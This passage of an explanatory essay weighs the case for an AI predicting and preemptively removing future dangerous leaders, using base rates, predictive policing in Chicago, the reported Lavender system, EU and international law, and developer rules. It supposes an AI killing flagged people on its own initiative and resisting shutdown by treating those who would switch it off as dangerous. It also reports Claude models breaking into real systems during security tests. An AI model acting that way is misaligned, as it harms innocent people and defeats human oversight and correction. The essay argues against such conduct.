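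The ratio is worse if we count catastrophes averted, because a successor may order the same massacre. If removing the dangerous person changes nothing in half of the 16 cases, acting against all 715 people averts eight catastrophes and targets 699 harmless people, or about 87 for each catastrophe averted.

Existing tests are far less accurate. Fazel and colleagues' figures give a likelihood ratio of about 1.4 for tools that predict violence. At that ratio, the AI would act against roughly 350 harmless people for each dangerous one.

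### A million deaths against 44 wrongs

A supporter of preemption can accept all these numbers and still want the AI to act. Suppose that each catastrophe would kill a million people. The expected-harm rule says to intervene if p × H × s > C, and for each person with a flag the left side is

0.022 × 1,000,000 × 0.5 = 11,000 deaths averted

Even if the AI killed all 715 people, it would save about 8 million lives. Most of the 715 are harmless, but that does not answer this argument, because the calculation already includes their deaths.

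But the same calculation would justify far too many killings. With a million deaths at stake and a 50% chance that removal works, it would justify killing anyone whose p is above one in 500,000. Before any test, the average candidate in the example has a p of 0.2%, which is 1,000 times that threshold, so the calculation would justify killing all 10,000 candidates without testing anyone.

An estimate of the benefit of removing a candidate has to account for the successor. The benefit is p − r, where p is the risk if the candidate is not removed and r is the risk that remains after the removal. For a candidate picked at random, this is about zero because the replacement is just as dangerous on average.

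When H is enormous, even a tiny difference between p and r seems to justify killing, but nobody could measure a difference that small. With a likelihood ratio of 1.4, a flag raises a candidate's risk from 0.20% to about 0.29%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference, researchers would need to follow about 50,000 leaders in each group, but only 1,044 people led the world's countries between 1989 and 2018. The difference might also be negative. If a test mostly flagged blunt, stubborn people, and such people were more likely to refuse to take part in a massacre, removing them would lead to more deaths.

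Milder measures may also prevent most of the harm. The people in the example are dangerous only if they gain power, so killing them adds little where a state can enforce a ban on their holding office. But if a ban averted seven of the eight catastrophes, killing would avert one more, and a million lives is still more than 715. The case for milder measures is therefore strongest if killing is no more effective than a ban, which is possible. In their study of assassinations, Jones and Olken found no sign that killing a leader prevents new wars, though they could not rule out a useful reduction.

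The calculation also leaves out how the targets would react. A general who learns that an AI has flagged him has a reason to seize power while he still can. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described a similar problem between states, in which each side may strike first only because it fears that the other is about to. Foreign governments would also respond. Suppose that each killing of a prominent politician had a 0.1% chance of starting a war that killed ten million people. Over 715 killings, the expected toll would be about 7 million deaths, which would nearly cancel the 8 million lives saved. These numbers are invented, but a 0.1% risk of war does not seem high for an attack on another country's likely next president.

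Outsiders could check the AI's criteria for mistakes only if its operators published them, but dangerous people could then learn how to avoid being flagged.

### Whether rights settle the question

Many people would reject the calculation even if its numbers were right, because acting on it would punish people for things they have not done. The 699 harmless people have done nothing to lose their claim to life or liberty, and neither, so far, have the 16 dangerous ones.

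Defenders of preemption can point out that states already restrict innocent people. A health authority may quarantine a traveler who probably has no infection, and a court may hold a defendant who later turns out to be innocent. But quarantine is short, and the authority can often test for the infection. The traveler also benefits from the quarantine policy, as does everyone else in the community, whereas a person killed by an AI gets no benefit from the system.

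Some philosophers who believe in rights allow violating them when that is the only way to avert a catastrophe. Whether this exception applies here depends on whether one considers each killing separately or the policy as a whole. Killing any one flagged person has only about a 1% chance of averting a catastrophe, but the whole policy would almost certainly avert some. Someone who thinks each person is owed a justification will focus on the 1%, while someone who compares policies by their total effects will focus on the 8 million. More accurate data would not settle this disagreement, though a much better test would make it less important by raising the 1%.

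### How many mistakes each measure can bear

Suppose that acting against a dangerous person does an amount of good B, and acting against a harmless one does an amount of harm C. Acting is worthwhile on average if PPV × B > (1 − PPV) × C, which gives

PPV > C / (B + C)

If acting against a harmless person is as bad as missing a dangerous one, acting on a test's flags is justified only when its positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who are dangerous, is above 50%. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". Read literally, this makes the first mistake ten times as bad as the second, so the PPV must be above about 91%. If 20 people in 10,000 are dangerous, a test that found 16 of them could then flag at most one of the 9,980 harmless people.

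A pure calculation of expected deaths makes B so large that almost any PPV will do. Courts and police forces instead tend to demand more certainty as the measure becomes harsher. One possible set of standards is:

| Measure | Harmless people one might accept for each dangerous one | PPV this requires | Is 2.2% enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A closer look at public records | 1,000 | 0.1% | Yes |
| Interviews and financial checks | 100 | 1% | Yes |
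| A ban from the highest offices | 10 to 100 | 1% to 9% | Disputed |
| Long detention | 0.1 | 91% | No |
| Killing | None, as far as anyone can tell | Close to 100%, with an attack about to happen | No |

Other people would choose different numbers, especially for the ban, where the number depends heavily on how much one values voters' right to choose. But the gap between the second row and the fourth is too wide for reasonable changes to close, so a prediction that easily justifies an interview may fall far short of justifying detention.

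The table assumes that whoever receives the prediction will use it only for the measure it was meant for. In Chicago, this went wrong.

### Chicago's list of people at risk

In March 2013, Chicago's police department put 426 people on a "Strategic Subjects List". A computer model had estimated their risk of becoming homicide victims based only on their links to earlier victims, such as having been arrested with someone who was later killed. The department then chose the final names partly based on its own intelligence. It hoped that local commanders would use the list to prevent shootings.

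*Predictions put into practice* (Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood, 2016) is an evaluation of the list's first year for the research organization RAND. Chicago had 405 homicides that year, and three of the victims were on the list, so its sensitivity was 0.7%. Its PPV was also about 0.7%, meaning that almost no one on the list was killed, even though their risk was 233 times that of an average resident.

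The commanders got almost no guidance on what to do with the names. In more than two-thirds of the presentations the researchers observed at the department's progress meetings, nobody mentioned the list. Most districts just told officers to contact the people on it. Homicides in the city fell after the list came out, but they had already been falling, and the researchers found similar drops when they pretended the program had begun in other months.

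To see whether the list protected anyone, Saunders and colleagues compared the people on it with others who had similar records and risk scores. Those on the list were no less likely to become victims of a shooting or homicide, but police were 2.88 times as likely to arrest them for a shooting. Only nine people on the list and five in the matched group were arrested for a shooting, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. The department attributed the difference to officers looking through the list for suspects after a shooting, which is plausible.

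Some of those arrests may have solved real crimes, and the researchers found no clear evidence that the list made anyone more violent. But police were using a model that predicted who would be killed to find suspects, and nobody had tested whether it could predict who would shoot. Saunders and colleagues warn that false positives matter little when the response is inexpensive and harmless but can become "a huge problem" when it is invasive. The developers later reported that a newer version was much more accurate, with 29% of its top 400 people involved in gun violence within 18 months. But better accuracy alone would not have stopped officers from misusing the list.

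### Using a prediction to offer help

A more careful project in the same city used predictions to decide whom to help. Heller, Jakubowski and colleagues trained a model on police records of almost 644,000 people for *Machine Learning Can Predict Shooting Victimization Well Enough to Help Prevent It* (2022). Almost 17% of the 500 people with the highest predicted risk were shot within the next 18 months. That is impressive for such a rare event, but the model was still wrong about five in six of them.

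One group of researchers studying shootings chose to predict victims because police records show fairly reliably who has been shot. Many shooters are never arrested, so a model trained on arrests would partly learn whom the police tend to suspect. Anyone trying to predict dangerous leaders has a similar problem, because courts have convicted few of the leaders responsible for atrocities, and which ones they convict depends heavily on who won.

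Heller and colleagues then worked out how much a city could reasonably spend on each of the 500 people. They put the social cost of a gunshot injury at about $2.3 million. If a program halved the risk, the expected-harm rule would give

0.166 × $2,300,000 × 0.5 = $190,900

so any program that cost less than this would pay for itself. Here the rule gives a sensible answer. A person whom the model wrongly flags gets a job or counseling they may not have needed, which wastes money but rarely hurts them. Heller and colleagues argue that the same error rate could be unacceptable if the police used the predictions to restrict people's liberty.

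A related model helped choose men for READI Chicago, a program that offered an 18-month job and therapy. Community organizations approached the men, who were free to refuse, and nobody gave the police the model's information about them. *Predicting and Preventing Gun Violence* (Bhatt, Heller and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial of the program with 2,456 men. Both the model and the outreach workers who referred men had found people at very high risk. The control group had 11 shooting and homicide victimizations for every 100 men over 20 months.

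Even so, the program had no statistically significant effect on the trial's main measure of serious violence. Among men referred by outreach workers, arrests for shootings and homicides fell by 79% and victimizations by 43%. These men were only part of the sample, though the researchers had planned in advance to examine them separately. Most of the improvement was among those the model also rated as high risk, which suggests that a model may work best alongside people who know the individuals. The trial also shows that predicting violence accurately does not guarantee preventing it, even with a generous intervention.

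### Lavender

The best-known reports of an army using AI to choose people to kill come from Israel's war in Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli publications +972 and Local Call published an investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham into a system called Lavender (Fortune, 2024). Abraham relied on unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

According to +972 Magazine's *'Lavender'*, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. Officers did not have to check why it had chosen someone. In a passage that Longreads (2024) reprinted, a source describes spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was male. At that speed, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts.

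The sources also told +972 Magazine that the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases. If that rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it had little or no connection to a militant group. Some reportedly had the same name as a militant or had acquired a militant's old phone. SKYNET made a similar mistake when it gave a journalist one of its highest scores. The sources also said that the army at first allowed a strike on a junior militant even if it was expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians. On those figures, the civilians nearby could far outnumber the people the system misidentified.

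The army denied much of this. In a statement to The Guardian, it said it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts must independently check that each target is lawful. Outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right, because the sources are anonymous and the army has not published records that could settle the question.

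If the sources are right, an army at war treated a PPV of about 90% as enough to kill people with little further checking. Lavender reportedly estimated whether a man currently belonged to an armed group, in a territory where tens of thousands of men did. That is easier to predict than a future atrocity. The case also suggests that requiring human approval may achieve little if the person approving has only 20 seconds and can't see the reasons for the prediction.

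### Europe's ban on predicting crime from personality

The European Union's AI Act bans one version of the idea. Article 5(1)(d) prohibits AI systems that rely solely on profiling a person, or on their personality traits and characteristics, to assess or predict their risk of committing a crime. Profiling means using automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The ban does not cover AI that supports a human assessment of whether a person was involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity.

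The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amendment added new bans concerning sexual images but did not change the wording of this one, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The ban has applied since February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it took effect only on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) notes that most of the member states at the relevant meeting saw no need to change the list of banned practices, largely because they had so little experience with it.

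An official explanation in the Act, on the European Commission's *Recital 42* page, cites the presumption of innocence and says that people "should always be judged on their actual behaviour". This seems to rule out an AI that predicts from callousness alone which politicians would commit genocide.

Yet the ban would not apply to many of the cases in the debate about leaders. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, it covers mainly the police, courts and others acting for them, so an electoral commission that tested candidates might fall outside it. The word "solely" also allows a system to combine a personality score with other evidence, although official guidelines say that the other evidence must be real and substantial. And the Act does not cover AI that governments use only for military, defense or national security purposes, which are the most likely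 reasons a state would want to stop a foreign dictator.

Another part of Article 5, which may be more relevant to elections, bans AI scores based on people's social behavior or personality when they lead to unjustified or disproportionate treatment. A candidate kept off the ballot because of an AI score could argue that this was disproportionate, but no court seems to have decided such a case.

Systems that fall outside the ban can still do damage. The Future of Privacy Forum describes OxRec, which the Dutch probation service used about 44,000 times a year to estimate people's risk of reoffending. An investigation found that it had misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, which would be about 11,000 a year. The justice ministry told the service to correct OxRec or stop using it.

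### Detention and killing under international law

The presumption of innocence mainly protects people accused of a crime and does not forbid every preventive measure. European human rights law allows some preventive detention. In *S., V. and A. v. Denmark* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights accepted that Danish police could hold football fans for more than seven hours to prevent a fight, but it required the threatened offense to be specific, particularly about the place, time and likely victims. A forecast that a legislator might order a massacre if he became president in 15 years would meet none of these conditions.

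The rules on killing are stricter still. Outside armed conflict, United Nations principles adopted in 1990 allow officials to shoot to kill only when this is strictly unavoidable to protect life. *McCann v. United Kingdom* (1995) concerned a false alarm in Gibraltar, where British soldiers in 1988 shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army, believing they were about to set off a car bomb by remote control. The three had been planning an attack, but they had no weapons or detonator with them and there was no bomb in the car. The European Court of Human Rights accepted that the soldiers' belief was honest, but found by ten votes to nine that Britain had violated the right to life, partly because the authorities had not allowed enough for the chance that their intelligence was wrong.

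In armed conflict, soldiers may attack enemy fighters without waiting for an imminent threat. They may attack civilians only while they are taking a direct part in the fighting, and when in doubt they must treat a person as a civilian. Israel's Supreme Court ruled in 2006 that the country's army may carry out some targeted killings of civilians who take part in hostilities. The court required the army to have well-founded information and to prefer arrest where possible, and it required an independent investigation afterward.

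None of these rules lets a state kill someone because of a personality score. But states don't always follow the rules, and often interpret them loosely. For example, a US executive order bans assassination, but successive administrations have not treated killings in war or self-defense as assassination.

### What developers tell their models

An AI might also decide for itself that someone was too dangerous to live or to hold office. Leading developers have written rules firmly against this, but the rules work through training, which does not physically prevent an AI from breaking them.

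Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (2026) introduced a document describing how the company wants its AI model, Claude, to think and behave. Under the constitution, Claude should prefer cautious options, such as raising concerns or declining to continue, over drastic action on its own initiative. For now, Claude should also more or less rule out reporting human wrongdoing to outsiders without permission. Killing or disabling a suspected future tyrant would be far more drastic than making such a report.

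The constitution's reasons apply closely to dangerous leaders. Claude often cannot verify what people tell it or see the wider situation, and some users work hard to deceive it. Every copy of a model has the same weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, so copies tend to make the same mistakes. A rival who wanted to remove a candidate could therefore feed false evidence to an AI that acted on predictions, and a trick that worked on one copy might work on all of them.

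The document also includes a few absolute prohibitions, which Anthropic calls hard constraints. One forbids helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme control over society. These constraints limit what Claude itself does and do not require it to stop others from doing the same things. This directly rejects the expected-harm rule, under which an AI should break a prohibition whenever doing so prevents enough harm. The constitution asks Claude to hold firm even against an argument it cannot immediately refute.

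The constitution asks Claude to refuse to help with more ordinary abuses of power, much as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes the constitution as saying that this holds "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself". Claude can refuse without judging whether the person asking is a psychopath. Such refusals restore some of the protection that Forethought fears will disappear when AI replaces soldiers and officials, because a leader would again need the cooperation of something that can refuse.

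OpenAI's Model Spec is a similar public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (October 2026), the company reorganized it around five values, including human agency, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models should serve what people value, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. An AI that removed a candidate because of its own forecast would be acting without anyone's instructions and would take the choice away from voters. A 2025 version more explicitly told models not to act as enforcers of law or morality, for example as vigilantes.

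The drawback of these rules is that an AI that correctly concluded that a general was about to begin a massacre might do no more than refuse to help and alert the people it worked for, who might be on the general's side. Whether the rules are justified despite this drawback depends largely on how often such an AI would be right. If its PPV were 2.2%, meaning that only 2.2% of the people it flagged were dangerous, the rules would prevent many more wrongs than they allowed.

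Written rules also do not guarantee behavior. Anthropic says that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but the tests had mistakenly been connected to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behavior misaligned but found no attempt to conceal it.

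A model that attacks a real company after mistaking it for part of an exercise might make the same mistake about a real politician, although none of these models was acting to stop a dangerous person. The people who set up the tests are partly to blame, because the instructions were false. But an AI with the power to detain or kill would also sometimes receive false instructions, from careless operators and from enemies.

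### Who would set the criteria

Someone would have to decide what counts as dangerous, how high the predicted probability must be before the AI acts, and what the AI may do. These choices are political. A government and a separatist movement might each call the other's leader a future war criminal. Even people who agree that the AI should prevent aggressive wars would disagree about which wars are aggressive.

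An AI developer is one possible authority, since it already writes the rules for its models. *The Code Is Not the Law* (Klaassen and Schroeder, 2026) criticizes Anthropic's use of the word "constitution" because it may obscure who has the power to shape an AI's behavior. The document's instruction to refuse illegitimate requests from Anthropic is valuable, but Anthropic wrote it and can rewrite it. Voters have no say in those changes, though they usually have at least some say in changing a country's constitution. This matters less while the document mainly tells Claude what to refuse. If it told Claude which potential leaders to stop, a private company would be deciding who may govern.

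Governments have more legitimacy, at least in democracies, but also more reason to abuse the system. The large number of false positives would make abuse hard to detect. Suppose that whoever controls the AI in the example adds 20 harmless rivals to the 715 people flagged. The PPV falls from 2.24% to 2.18%, a change too small for any auditor to notice even if the outcomes were known. Each rival could truthfully protest that he was harmless, but this wouldn't expose the abuse, because the 699 people flagged by mistake could say the same.

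The person in control might also be the kind of leader whom the system is meant to stop. A rough guess from the record of mass killings is that 1% to 3% of national leaders are responsible for one. If control passed through ten people over 50 years and each had a 2% chance of being that dangerous, the chance that at least one of them was would be

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 18%

The true figure could be higher, because control of such a system would attract people who want power over others. It could also be lower if several institutions had to agree on each decision. A dictator who controlled the system could do far more harm than an ordinary one. Most dictators have had to worry about rivals, plotters and foreign enemies, but this dictator could remove them all before they acted.

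Supporters might answer that no human should be in control and that a sufficiently wise AI could set its own criteria. That would prevent a dictator from taking it over, but the AI would still get its values from its developers' training, including any mistakes they made. If those values were slightly wrong, people might be unable to correct them, because an AI that stops dangerous people might well treat anyone trying to switch it off as dangerous. The God Machine avoids this problem only because its inventors assume that it works as intended.

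Dividing the power would be safer. One body could define the outcomes, another could run the AI, and a court could hear the accused person and decide, with a right of appeal. The AI's prediction would be evidence, which the court could reject if it rested on personality alone. But the court's decision might have no effect on a head of government who can ignore its rulings.
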